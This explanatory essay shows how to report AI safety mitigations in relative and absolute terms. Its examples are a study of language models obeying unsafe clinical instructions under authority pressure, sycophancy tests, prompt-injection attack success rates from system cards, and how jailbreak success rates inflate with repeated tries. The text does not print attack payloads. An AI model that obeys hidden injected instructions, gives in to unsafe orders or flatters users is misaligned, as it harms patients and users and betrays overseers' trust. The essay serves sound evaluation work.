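# Relative and absolute effects of AI safety mitigations, and whether proxy measures predict harm

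## What it means to say that a safeguard cut harm by a given percentage

A safety mitigation, or safeguard, is any change made to an AI system to reduce harmful behaviour. It may be further training, a filter on inputs or outputs, a monitor that checks the system's work, or an extra sentence in its instructions. Developers and researchers usually report the effect as a percentage, such as a 40% or 90% cut in harmful answers. That percentage combines two rates. The baseline rate is how often the bad event happens without the safeguard, and the residual rate is how often it still happens with it. The percentage also depends on what the researchers count as a bad event, which is nearly always something easier to observe than injury or loss, such as a model's answer to a test question.

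### The reminder study

A study led from Mount Sinai in New York tested how often large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) follow an unsafe instruction in a hospital, and whether a short safety reminder makes them do so less often. Across 20 models, reminders lowered the share of harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. *Communications Medicine* published the study online in September 2026, according to Market Business News.

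*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026), the preprint of the study, describes a test using 601 cases. Of these, 501 were vignettes, short invented scenes developed from 50 hand-written templates. For example, a supervisor wants a procedure to go ahead without formal consent to keep the day's schedule on time. The other 100 started from real discharge recommendations in MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised hospital records. The investigators added to each an invented request that contradicted it. For example, the chart recommends repeat blood tests within a week, but someone asks the model not to arrange them, to reduce workload.

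Every case ended in four options. Option A was to comply, B was a half-measure, C was the safe course, and D was to escalate to someone else or add a further safeguard. The researchers classed both A and B as unsafe and counted either as a harmful answer. They put each case to each model under a neutral framing and under six kinds of pressure modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, such as a direct order from a senior doctor or a promise that somebody else would take the blame. When a prompt included the reminder, it came just before the options. One version appealed to hospital policy and the law, another told the model to prefer the option with less immediate risk to the patient, and another told it to verify identity and consent and to escalate if it could not.

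The experiment produced 10,096,800 outputs from only 601 cases. It ran each case ten times for every combination of 20 models, 7 framings, 3 wordings of each framing and 4 reminder states (no reminder or one of three versions). According to Market Business News, all ten answers fell into the same category in 80.4% of these groups of identical runs.

### Several ways to state one change

*LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, Omar's supplement to the preprint, lists raw counts that add up to 417,867 harmful answers out of 2,524,200 without a reminder and 762,537 out of 7,572,600 with one. The second count of harmful answers is larger because three quarters of all runs carried a reminder, so the counts can only be compared as shares of their totals. Those shares are 16.6% without a reminder and 10.1% with one, and every common measure of effect is calculated from these two rates.

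The absolute reduction is the baseline rate minus the residual rate. The relative reduction is that difference divided by the baseline rate, which gives the share of the original problem that the safeguard removed. The risk ratio is the residual rate divided by the baseline rate, or one minus the relative reduction. The number needed to treat, a term from medicine, is one divided by the absolute reduction. It is the average number of cases the safeguard must cover to prevent one bad event. The odds ratio needs a little more explanation, given below. Here are all of these measures for the reminder study, calculated from the raw counts, so the last digit may differ from what the rounded rates would give.

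| Measure | All 601 cases | Vignettes | Discharge cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate | 16.6% | 10.6% | 46.6% |
| Residual rate | 10.1% | 7.2% | 24.5% |
| Absolute reduction | 6.5 points | 3.4 points | 22.1 points |
| Relative reduction | 39% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk ratio | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Odds ratio | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Number needed to treat | 15 | 30 | 4.5 |

The "points" in the table are percentage points, which are often confused with percent. A fall from 16.6% to 10.1% is a fall of 6.5 percentage points, or 39 percent of the starting rate. If a report says that reminders "cut harmful answers by 6.5%", readers may take 6.5% off 16.6% and conclude that the rate fell only to 15.5%. Even people who teach these measures can make this mistake. In *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool*, Zacher, Berger-Höger and colleagues (2022) describe an online lesson on relative and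 absolute reductions. They explain that a fall from 10% to 5% and a fall from 2% to 1% are both relative reductions of 50%, but they then give the absolute reduction in the first case as "5%" rather than 5 percentage points.

Zacher and colleagues also describe a case from 1995, when women in Britain were warned that third-generation contraceptive pills increased the risk of life-threatening blood clots by 100%. That figure was correct, because the risk had gone from 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. The absolute increase was one extra clot for every 7,000 women, or about 0.014 percentage points. Zacher and colleagues link the relative figure to widespread fear, the withdrawal of the pill and a rise in abortions, and they doubt that the absolute figure would have had a similar effect.

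The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 10% chance is odds of about 0.11. The odds ratio divides the odds with the safeguard by the odds without it. When the event is rare, odds are nearly equal to probabilities, so the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio. When the event is common, the two ratios can differ widely. On the discharge cases, reminders cut the risk of a harmful answer by 47% but the odds of one by 63%. A writer who wanted the effect to look larger could truthfully quote the second figure.

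Odds ratios are common because logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested whether five models would go along with a wrong suggestion in the prompt, which is what sycophancy means here, when diagnosing dental and facial conditions. When the prompt presented the wrong diagnosis as a specialist's opinion, the odds of sycophancy were 2.92 times what they were with the bare suggestion. How much more often sycophancy occurred depends on the starting rate, so reading the ratio as "nearly three times as often" may be far off. An odds ratio of 2.92 raises a starting rate of 10% to 24.5%, which is about two and a half times as often, but it raises a starting rate of 50% to 74.5%, which is only one and a half times as often.

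The number needed to treat has a different limitation, which is that it can only be read in the unit used for the rates. In the reminder study, fifteen means fifteen answers to prompts that each contained an unsafe instruction, not fifteen patients or fifteen ordinary requests to a hospital's chatbot.

The three columns of the table also differ a lot, although the models and the reminders were the same throughout. The headline figure weights vignettes and discharge cases five to one because the researchers had five times as many vignettes. With equal numbers of each, the same safeguard would have cut the pooled rate from 28.6% to 15.9%, a fall of 12.7 points instead of 6.5, or 45% instead of 39%.

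### Failures, safe answers and what each lumps together

The relative effect of a safeguard depends heavily on whether the writer reports the change in failures or in safe answers. If a safeguard cuts a model's failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, failures fall by 90%, while safe answers rise from 99.0% to 99.9%, a relative gain of 0.9%. The same change looks very large by the first measure and negligible by the second. For the Mount Sinai reminders, the two figures are a 39% cut in harmful answers and a gain of just under 8% in safe ones.

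The absolute difference avoids this problem because its size is 0.9 points (or 6.5 points) whether one counts failures or successes. The odds ratio also avoids it in a sense, since switching from failures to successes only replaces the ratio with its reciprocal.

Whichever side the writer picks, the label covers more than one kind of answer. By Omar's counts, when models saw a reminder, the share of answers choosing option C, the safe course itself, fell from 57.6% to 51.2%, while the share choosing option D, which was usually escalation, rose from 25.8% to 38.7%. That makes about two extra D answers for every harmful answer avoided. This is unsurprising, since the reminders recommend escalation, and it may well be a good trade. But escalation takes staff time on a busy ward, and because every case in the test contained an unsafe request, the experiment doesn't measure how often a reminder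 leads a model to escalate when nothing is wrong.

Figures can also be mislabeled when one paper cites another. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, a later paper on supervising clinical models, cites the Mount Sinai work in its introduction as evidence that social pressure raises harmful decisions from 9.6% to 16%. In the supplement, however, both figures count option A alone and come from one kind of pressure, the senior doctor's order, with a reminder (9.6%) and without one (16%). The increase is therefore apparently the effect of leaving out the reminder. The correct comparison counts both A and B, with no reminder in either condition. Harmful decisions then rise from 16.1% under the neutral framing to 17.6% under the order, a relative increase of 9% rather than the 67% implied by the misquoted figures. The preprint probably contributed to the error, since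 its text presents the option A rates for each kind of pressure as if they covered both harmful options.

### From a score to harm

Even if the arithmetic and labels are correct, the 39% figure measures only a fall in the share of test answers that matched a list of harmful ones. A claim about harm to patients has to hold at every step, from the grader's verdict to the model's behaviour on the test, its behaviour in real use, and the effect on people.

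The grader, which may be a person, a rule or another AI model, decides whether a response counts as a failure. The reminder study used a rule that checked for the letters A and B. A major advantage of multiple choice is that such a rule rarely misidentifies the model's choice, but it also treats very different choices as equal. Leaving a daily laxative out of a patient's discharge instructions counted as one harmful answer, and so did skipping the required notifications after a critical brain scan.

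Models can behave differently in use than on a test for many reasons, one obvious reason being the format. The models in this study chose from a menu on which two of the four items spelled out a safe response. An assistant on a ward has to come up with the safe response itself, often in the middle of a longer exchange, with a user who can rephrase and ask again. The number of tries a user gets (the attempt budget) changes the rate by itself. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested conditions closer to these, using simulated patients who pressed 20 models for unnecessary emergency care over 1,875 encounters. The rate of giving in ranged from 0% to 100% across models, and a model's general capability was a poor predictor of its rate. The paper concludes that static benchmarks (fixed sets of questions) do not adequately predict safety under social pressure. That seems fair, but its patients were simulated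 too, so the result is evidence that one test can fail to stand in for another, which is weaker than evidence about hospitals.

The harm from a bad answer also depends on whether the reader acts on it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians saw a model's diagnoses, some of them wrong, in one of several formats. With the standard output, physicians followed a wrong diagnosis in 25.0% or 30.6% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. When the model offered a list of possible diagnoses, they followed its wrong first choice in 63.3% or 80.0% of cases. If rates like these applied to ward instructions, which is a large assumption, preventing 6.5 bad answers in every hundred would prevent between 1.6 and 5.2 bad actions, and we still wouldn't know how many of those would have hurt anyone. Researchers often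 measure neither actions nor harm, and say so. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which graded chatbot answers to questions about lung disease, reports that it did not evaluate whether patients understood the answers, whether they sought care, what medicines they took or how they fared.

A proxy is a quantity measured at one point in this chain and used in place of a quantity further along. In clinical trials it is called a surrogate endpoint. Whether a quantity is a proxy depends on the question being asked. The share of A and B answers is the outcome itself if the question is how 20 models respond to 601 prompts, but it becomes a proxy when someone uses it to argue that patients will be safer.

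### Two meanings of "absolute"

Like relative figures, absolute figures can mislead. The 10.1% is absolute in the sense that it is a rate and not a ratio of two rates, but it is still a test-set rate, the share of failures on prompts that an evaluator chose. A deployment rate is the share of failures over real use, which developers often state per 100,000 turns of conversation. Subtracting one test-set rate from another gives the absolute reduction on the test. The absolute reduction in real use, such as in a hospital, cannot be calculated from those two rates alone.

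The discharge cases show how easily the two get mixed up. The preprint calls them "real-world" data, which makes their baseline rate of 46.6% look alarming. Clinicians had written the recommendations for actual patients, but the investigators invented the requests to ignore them, one for every case. The study therefore doesn't measure how often staff ask a clinical AI system to do this.

According to Market Business News, the published paper calls the work a proof of concept and states that it does not estimate clinical risk in deployed systems. In the preprint, Omar and colleagues likewise wrote that their design limits how directly the rates translate to clinical use, but also that a rate of even 8 to 12% "would be unacceptable in clinical practice". That compares a test-set rate with a standard for deployment, which requires knowing how common unsafe instructions are in practice, and the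 study does not report this.

The absolute reduction depends on what share of requests are risky. In a hypothetical case, one request in 1,000 contains an unsafe instruction, the models respond to it exactly as they did on the test, and they never fail otherwise. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are then risky, and the models fail on 16.6 of them without a reminder and 10.1 with one. The relative reduction is still 39%, but the absolute reduction falls from 6.5 per 100 to 6.5 per 100,000, and the number needed to treat rises from 15 answers to about 15,400.

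## Decide when to use relative and when to use absolute figures

A manager deciding whether to pay for the reminders in the hypothetical hospital would probably be more impressed by a 39% cut in harmful answers than by 6.5 fewer in every 100,000 requests, although both describe the same effect. Medical researchers have mostly found in experiments that relative figures make people more willing to accept a treatment. There is evidence that relative effects tend to stay similar across groups of patients, which is a good reason to keep calculating them. The choice of figure therefore depends on what the reader will do with it.

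### How the form of a number changes decisions

Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions*, asked 2,978 adults to imagine that they had high cholesterol and that a doctor had offered them statins, pills that lower cholesterol. They would take one pill a day and pay $50 a month. The online trial then showed each person one of six statements of the benefit, chosen at random. All six described the same effect, a 30% cut in the risk of developing heart disease within ten years, from 6% to 4.2% for people like them.

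One group read the relative reduction. The other five each read an absolute figure: the absolute reduction (1.8 percentage points), the number needed to treat (about 56), the rates with and without statins, the number of tablets needed to prevent one case (which works out at about 200,000), or plain counts of people ("natural frequencies"). In the relative group, 74% chose to take statins, compared with between 51% and 56% in the other five.

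Before showing any of these figures, the researchers asked participants to rate how hard it would be for them to get heart disease, to pay the money and to take a daily pill. Subtracting the last two ratings from the first gives a rough score for how much each person stood to gain from statins. People with higher scores chose statins more often in every group, but the relative figure raised uptake by about 20 percentage points whether the score was low or high. With absolute figures, predicted uptake was 46% for someone at the lower quartile of the score and 63% for someone at the upper quartile. With the relative figure, it was 66% even at the lower quartile, about the same as for someone at the upper quartile who saw absolute figures.

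The participants don't seem to have noticed this happening. Their confidence in the decision did not differ significantly between the groups, and when they later saw all six formats, 30% preferred the relative one, almost as many as preferred natural frequencies (31%). The trial has obvious limits, since the decision was imaginary, most participants had little personal experience of heart disease or high cholesterol, and 63% had at least 17 years of education. Still, participants' numeracy scores made little difference to the result, so it's doubtful that a more typical sample would have resisted the relative figure better.

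Other studies found an effect in the same direction, though its size varies. *What do we know about communicating risk?* (Moore, Derry and colleagues, 2008) describes a study of patients with high blood pressure. Few of these patients would have refused treatment when told the relative reduction in risk, but 23% would have refused when told the absolute reduction, 32% when told the number needed to treat and 56% when told their own probability of benefiting. The three absolute formats differed much more than the five in the statin trial, which all came within five points of each other. Moore and colleagues do not give the number of patients, and they warn that knowledge of framing effects rests on a few relatively small studies, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

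Framing affects doctors as well. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk* (Alonso-Coello, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues, 2013) cites evidence that clinicians are more willing to prescribe a drug when told that it halves the risk of death than when the same effect is described as lowering the risk from 2% to 1%, or as saving one life for every 100 patients treated.

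### Harms, and harms set against benefits

Relative figures can also exaggerate a harm, as in the British pill warning of 1995. That episode had no comparison group that was given the absolute figure instead, so we can't tell how differently people would have reacted to it. *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication* (Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills, 2004) reports an experiment that is close to a controlled version of the episode.

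Interviewers telephoned 952 adults in Michigan in 1997 and asked them to imagine a friend who was very likely to get a crippling bone disease. A daily medicine would greatly reduce her risk, and 66.8% of respondents said they would recommend it. The interviewers then told some respondents that the medicine would also double her risk of breast cancer, and told others that it would raise that risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The share recommending the medicine fell by more than two-thirds among respondents who heard "double", and by less among those who heard the absolute figures.

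The experiment also told other respondents that the medicine would cut the risk of heart disease, either "by more than half" or from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500. Here the format made no apparent difference, and the two versions raised recommendations about equally. Hembroff and colleagues suggest that the absolute risk of heart disease was roughly what respondents had already assumed. If so, a relative figure misleads mainly when readers assume a baseline far from the true one. Readers often do this for rare events. Moore and colleagues report that Americans overestimate the deaths from very rare causes, such as botulism, by a factor of almost 100.

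In the last part of the interview, respondents had to weigh the two effects against each other. The heart benefit was 30 fewer cases per 10,000 women, and the harm was one extra case of breast cancer, so on these numbers the benefit outweighed the harm even without counting the bone disease. But when both effects were given in relative terms, respondents recommended the medicine about as rarely as if they had heard only about the cancer. Twice as many recommended it when both were given in absolute terms. When the harm was absolute but the benefit relative, recommendations returned almost to their original level.

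Alonso-Coello and colleagues call this last combination "mismatched framing". A developer reporting on an AI safeguard could easily produce it, perhaps without noticing, by writing that a filter blocks 90% of successful attacks and raises refusals of legitimate requests by only half a percentage point. Both statements could be accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from them whether the filter prevents more trouble than it causes.

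### Readers barely notice how large a relative reduction is

*Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions* (Sorensen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues, 2008) found that the size of a relative risk reduction had little effect on whether people accepted a drug. In face-to-face interviews, 1,519 Danes aged 40 or over heard about a drug to prevent heart attacks, with mild side effects and a cost of about £45 a year. The relative reduction they were told varied at random from 10% to 60%. Acceptance was 49% for the 10% reduction and between 58% and 60% for every larger one. Raising the reduction from 10% to 60% therefore increased acceptance by only about 11 percentage points, and nearly all of that increase came between 10% and 20%.

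Half of the respondents also heard that, at baseline, 10 in 1,000 patients like them would die of a heart attack within three years. If the drug cut deaths in the same proportion as heart attacks, it would prevent between one and six deaths per 1,000 people. Sorensen and colleagues expected such a low baseline to make people less willing to take the drug, but overall acceptance was 57% with the baseline and 58% without it. Respondents who heard the baseline showed a slight trend towards accepting stronger drugs more often, but the trend was no longer significant once the researchers left out the 10% group.

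About three-quarters of respondents said the size of the effect was not difficult to understand, and the share was the same whether or not they had heard the baseline. Those who hadn't heard it apparently didn't feel that anything was missing.

The study asked about an imaginary drug. All the respondents heard the phrase "slightly increased risk" and may have taken it to mean about 1% anyway. The study also complicates the claim that relative figures always persuade more. Sorensen and colleagues note that in an earlier, similar survey, about 80% of people accepted a drug whose benefit the interviewers gave as a number needed to treat, compared with about 60% in this one. They suspect the difference came from small variations in how the two studies described the disease, the price and the side effects. People who get little meaning from a number may well base their decision on the rest of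 the description.

Putting a baseline next to a percentage reduction may not be enough, because many readers will not combine the two. It is safer to do the arithmetic for them and give the rate both with and without the safeguard. Some buyers of AI systems do this arithmetic for a living, but the press and the public read safety claims too.

### Why medicine carries relative effects from one group to another

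Medical reviewers still calculate relative effects, because absolute effects vary with the patients' risk and the length of the trial, even when the drug works equally well. Suppose that statins prevent 30% of heart disease in everyone. The absolute reduction is then 0.3 percentage points in a group with a 1% risk, 1.8 points in a group with a 6% risk, and 6 points in a group with a 20% risk. A trial that follows the same patients for longer will also find a larger absolute reduction, because more of them will fall ill.

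Alonso-Coello and colleagues write that, according to the empirical evidence, relative effects are on average more consistent than absolute ones. They recommend estimating the relative effect across trials and then applying it to the baseline risk of each group that doctors can identify, which gives an absolute reduction for each group. The relative figure is an intermediate step, and the patient or doctor should receive the absolute one.

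The procedure fails if nobody reports the baseline. Alonso-Coello and colleagues cite an analysis of leading medical journals in which 68% of trials and cohort studies left absolute risks out of the abstract. About half of those articles did not report them elsewhere either, so readers could not make the conversion for roughly a third of the studies.

"On average" leaves room for exceptions, and there is a mathematical reason to expect some. If a mitigation cuts failures by the same proportion in systems with different failure rates, it can't also raise safe answers by the same proportion in all of them. Halving failures raises safe answers by 12.5% in a system that starts with 20% failures, but by only 1% in one that starts with 2%. A claim that the relative effect carries over must therefore refer to either failures or safe answers, and whether the effect does carry over depends on how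 the mitigation works.

An AI safeguard's relative effect depends on the share of otherwise successful attacks that it stops, and that share can differ between models. A filter that catches 80% of malicious instructions, regardless of whether the model would have obeyed them, cuts every model's failure rate by 80%. But if a filter catches all crude attacks and no subtle ones, its relative effect shrinks as models get better at resisting the crude ones. If a weak model falls for ten crude attacks and two subtle ones in every hundred attacks, the filter cuts its failure rate from 12% to 2%, a reduction of 83%. If a stronger model falls for only one crude attack and the same two subtle ones, the filter cuts its failure rate from 3% to 2%, a reduction of 33%.

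### Does the relative effect carry over between AI models?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published enough data on prompt injection to check this. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides a malicious instruction in something an AI agent will read during a task, such as a web page or an email. If the agent obeys, it may send private messages to a stranger. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported how often these attacks succeeded against its browser extension for four models, with and without improved safeguards. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. The reductions below are calculated from the published rates.

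| Model | Without safeguards | With improved safeguards | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 2.0% | 11.8 points | 86% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 1.9% | 11.9 points | 86% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 2.4% | 9.6 points | 80% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% | 6.6 points | 83% |

The medical argument fits these results well. Applying Sonnet 4's relative reduction to Opus 4.5's 8.0% baseline predicts a residual rate of 1.2%, close to the actual 1.4%. Subtracting Sonnet 4's absolute reduction of 11.8 points gives minus 3.8%, which is impossible. But the relative reduction is a poor guide to which model to use, because Sonnet 4.5 has the largest relative reduction in the table, while Opus 4.5 has the lowest rate of successful attacks.

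It was also a fairly easy test, because it used one attacker and one product, and the baselines differed by less than a factor of two. The older safeguards, which Anthropic tested in the same way, look less consistent. They cut attack success by about 22% for the two Sonnet models, 8% for Haiku 4.5 and 5% for Opus 4.5. Some of this variation may be noise. For Opus 4.5, the rate fell from 8.0% to 7.6%, and with about 2,500 attempts behind each figure, chance alone could easily produce that gap.

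The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a safety document that Anthropic published in May 2026, allows a harder test because it covers several settings. Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan, carried out the attacks in coding and in computer use, where the model operates an ordinary desktop. Professional testers devised the browser attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without and with safeguards, and the relative reduction, for models that write out their reasoning before acting ("with thinking").

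| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% to 2.09% (70%) | 7.14% to 5.11% (28%) | 31.5% to 0.5% (98%) |
| Opus 4.7 | 2.34% to 0.43% (82%) | 0.46% to 0.61% (a rise) | 40.0% to 4.2% (90%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.71% to 2.99% (76%) | 12.0% to 6.21% (48%) | 50.7% to 23.6% (53%) |
| Mythos Preview | 0% to 0% | 0.43% to 0.32% (26%) | 5.9% to 2.4% (59%) |

The coding results are the best evidence for using relative figures. If we exclude Mythos Preview, which the attacker almost never beat, and include the runs without thinking, the six baseline rates range from 2.34% to 45.26%. The safeguards cut each rate by 70% to 83%. The absolute reductions range from 1.9 to 36.6 percentage points, so the absolute reduction for one model would not have helped predict the reduction for another.

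The relative effect does not carry over from one setting to another, though. Opus 4.8 has almost the same baseline in coding and in computer use, at just over 7%, yet the safeguards removed 70% of successful attacks in coding and 28% in computer use. A difference in baselines can't explain this gap. Applying the 98% reduction from the browser to coding would have predicted a residual rate of 0.11%, but the actual rate was 19 times higher.

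The browser column is also a problem because the relative effect varies widely between models in a single setting, from 53% for Sonnet 4.6 to 98% for Opus 4.8. Six months earlier, it hardly varied. One possible reason is that many of the newer safeguards are probes, small detectors that Anthropic trains on a model's internal activity. If each model has its own probe, the four rows compare four somewhat different safeguards. Another possible reason is that the testers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and the attacks that still worked on the other models may have been easier or harder to detect. The published rates are not enough to determine which reason matters more.

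The absolute rates in the two documents aren't comparable either, because the browser tests were different. Anthropic had switched to a harder test because Opus 4.8 had come close to zero on the old one. The higher browser baseline for Opus 4.8 (31.5%, compared with 8.0% for Opus 4.5) therefore doesn't mean that the newer model was easier to trick.

### When the rates are close to zero

Relative figures become unstable when the baseline is very low. With safeguards on, the attack success rate of Opus 4.7 in computer use rose from 0.46% to 0.61%, a relative increase of a third. In a test of 2,800 attempts, that is about four more successful attacks.

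When a mitigation stops every attack, the relative reduction is 100% whether it prevented many successful attacks or few. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a browser test of "auto mode", which combines probes on incoming content with a second filter that blocks dangerous actions. No attack got through against Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, so the relative reduction was 100% for all three models. But with thinking on, the absolute reduction was about 30 successful attacks per 100 attempts for Mythos 5 and only about one for Sonnet 5, which resisted nearly all attacks without auto mode.

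The 100% reduction in the browser test did not carry over to coding either. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on coding with probes alone, the attack success rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, a relative reduction of 9%, or about three fewer successful attacks per 8,000 attempts. The two tests used different safeguards and different attacks, so the different results aren't surprising, but a buyer who had seen only the browser result might well have expected a much larger reduction in coding.

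### A rule for choosing

The simplest rule is to give the two rates first, with the unit they refer to, and then any other measure. "Successful attacks fell from 8.0% to 1.4% of attempts" is hardly longer than "successful attacks fell by 83%", and a reader can calculate every other measure from it. The 83% figure alone could also describe a fall from 80% to 14%.

If the reader has to decide whether a system is safe enough to use, the residual rate matters most. Anthropic wrote in its report on the browser extension that even a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk". That would be just as true if the rate had started at 8% or at 80%. When the rate is low, a number is clearer than a word such as "rare". Moore and colleagues report that people who read the European Union's term "very rare", which means less than 1 in 10,000, overestimated the frequency at least 400-fold.

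If readers have to weigh a benefit against a drawback, both should be given as absolute figures for the same number of requests. The coding results for Opus 4.8 give only the drawback. With safeguards on, attacks succeeded in 2.09% of attempts, compared with 0.43% for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic called this "a slight regression" and defended it as a better trade-off between robustness and false positives (harmless content that the safeguards flag by mistake). "Slight" fits the absolute increase of 1.7 percentage points, but the rate is nearly five times as high. More importantly, the table of coding results has no column for false positives, so readers can't weigh the increase in successful attacks against any reduction in false positives.

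A score that counts successes can make a large relative increase in failures look small. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.963 for resisting known prompt injections, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, it fell by 3.5%, while successful attacks became roughly 18 times as common.

The relative reduction is the right figure for predicting a safeguard's effect in a setting with a different baseline. The prediction requires a baseline measured in the new setting and, judging by the Anthropic data, the same safeguard and similar attacks. Suppose a company finds that attacks on its coding agent succeed 1% of the time. With similar safeguards, the 70% to 83% reduction measured in coding gives an expected rate of 0.17% to 0.30%. The 98% reduction measured in the browser would give 0.02%, which nothing in the coding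 data supports. Either the relative or the absolute reduction can be used to compare two safeguards on one test with one model, because both rank the safeguards in the same order when the baseline is shared.

In all of these cases, a relative figure needs its baseline beside it. Without one, readers can't work out the absolute effect and will probably assume a baseline of their own. The baseline can also be the rate that some users actually face. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic includes its safeguards in its own browser products, but not in the interface other companies use to build on the model. If so, a company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 4.8 would start from an attack success rate of 31.5%, at least on Anthropic's test. It couldn't work out that rate from the claim that safeguards cut successful attacks by 98%.

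## Find out what an attack success rate counts

For the July 2026 system card of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic measured how often hidden instructions could hijack the model during coding tasks. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With thinking on and no safeguards, the attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). Anthropic reports both figures side by side. Both are attack success rates from the same 8,000 attempts, yet one is 58 times the other. When a publication gives only one such figure, readers need to know what it counts before comparing it with any other, including the rate after a safeguard.

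### What the rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. They start with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. Doctors use these rates mainly to estimate survival among future patients. If the 65% referred to survival over two years and the 40% to survival over three, the comparison would be worthless no matter how many patients took part.

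An attack success rate is an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model, which has three parts. The success criterion defines which responses count as undesirable. The distribution of goals describes what attackers want from the system and how often they want each thing. The conditions cover everything else about the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can use. A test approximates the criterion with a grader and the distribution of goals with a finite list of harmful prompts.

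Chouldechova and colleagues say that a comparison of two rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. One is conceptual coherence, meaning that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The other is measurement validity, meaning that each rate accurately measures its own probability. A confidence interval doesn't establish either condition, because it only covers variation from sampling.

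An attack success rate is often invalid because of the prompts used to measure it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large 2024 comparison of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Each prompt was supposed to break a rule in the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Even without a jailbreak, models complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. But one prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy if the model complied, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless.

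A safeguard tested on such a list could lower the rate substantially just by making the model refuse harmless questions. The list also makes comparisons between categories less reliable. If the prompts about adult content are easy to comply with and the prompts about hate speech are extreme, a higher rate for adult content may only reflect the choice of prompts. Grader mistakes also threaten validity, and correcting for them requires separate statistical methods.

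### One try or 392

In jailbreak research, the attack success rate is usually the share of harmful prompts on which the attacker succeeds at least once, rather than the share of individual attempts that succeed. Researchers can therefore raise the rate by allowing more attempts per prompt, without improving the attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. Huang's group reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for a leading rival on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They drew one answer per prompt for the rival but 392 for their own method, eight under each of 49 output settings. A scoring model then picked the one of those 392 answers most likely to count as a success, and the prompt counted as a success if the grader judged that answer harmful.

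If a prompt has only a 1% chance of success on a single try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%. The difference in counting alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between 0.31 and 0.89, so we can't tell from the published figures which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given the rival method 392 tries.

They then reran the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, with the same 100 prompts and 49 answers per prompt under every setting. The success rate on a single try stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings. The rate of at least one success in 49 tries was much higher, and it rose as the settings made the model's output more random. So the settings had little effect on the average chance of success, but a large effect on how that chance was spread across prompts. Greater randomness made success less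 likely on many prompts, but it also raised more prompts from practically no chance of success to a small one, which is enough when there are 49 tries.

An extreme hypothetical case shows how much the spread of successes across prompts matters. Suppose 20 out of 100 prompts always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is 20% after one try and still 20% after 49. If each of the 100 prompts instead has a 20% chance of succeeding on every try, the rate is again 20% after one try but over 99.99% after 49.

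Chouldechova and colleagues also compared plain repetition with real jailbreaks. Chu's comparison had reported the best of about 50 tries for each of 17 jailbreak methods, but its baseline used each unaltered prompt only once. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the baseline success rate was 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried each unaltered prompt 50 times, the rate was 83%. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on this model, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable, because the two groups used different graders and the rerun used an unusually random output setting. Still, the result makes it doubtful that many of the published methods work better than repeating the unaltered prompt.

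### Other differences behind the same name

Besides the number of tries, papers differ in how they choose which attack to count. Some report the success rate of the single attack that works on the most goals. Others choose the best attack separately for each goal. If one attack works on half of the goals and a second attack works on the other half, the first method gives 50% and the second gives 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers that use the same label, "Top-1", for both. They also found that many papers define their rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Unless the researchers logged every attempt, it is often impossible to make the rates comparable afterwards.

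The denominator can differ too. In its November 2025 browser tests, Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model encountered. This is reasonable because a clumsy model may never reach the web page with the hidden instruction, and counting those attempts as failed attacks would make the model look robust. But a user who wants to know how often an agent would be hijacked also needs to know how often it encounters attacks. For the July 2026 version of the test, Anthropic selected environments in which the model always sees the attack, so counting all attempts and counting only encounters give the same rate.

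### What a safeguard does to a persistent attacker

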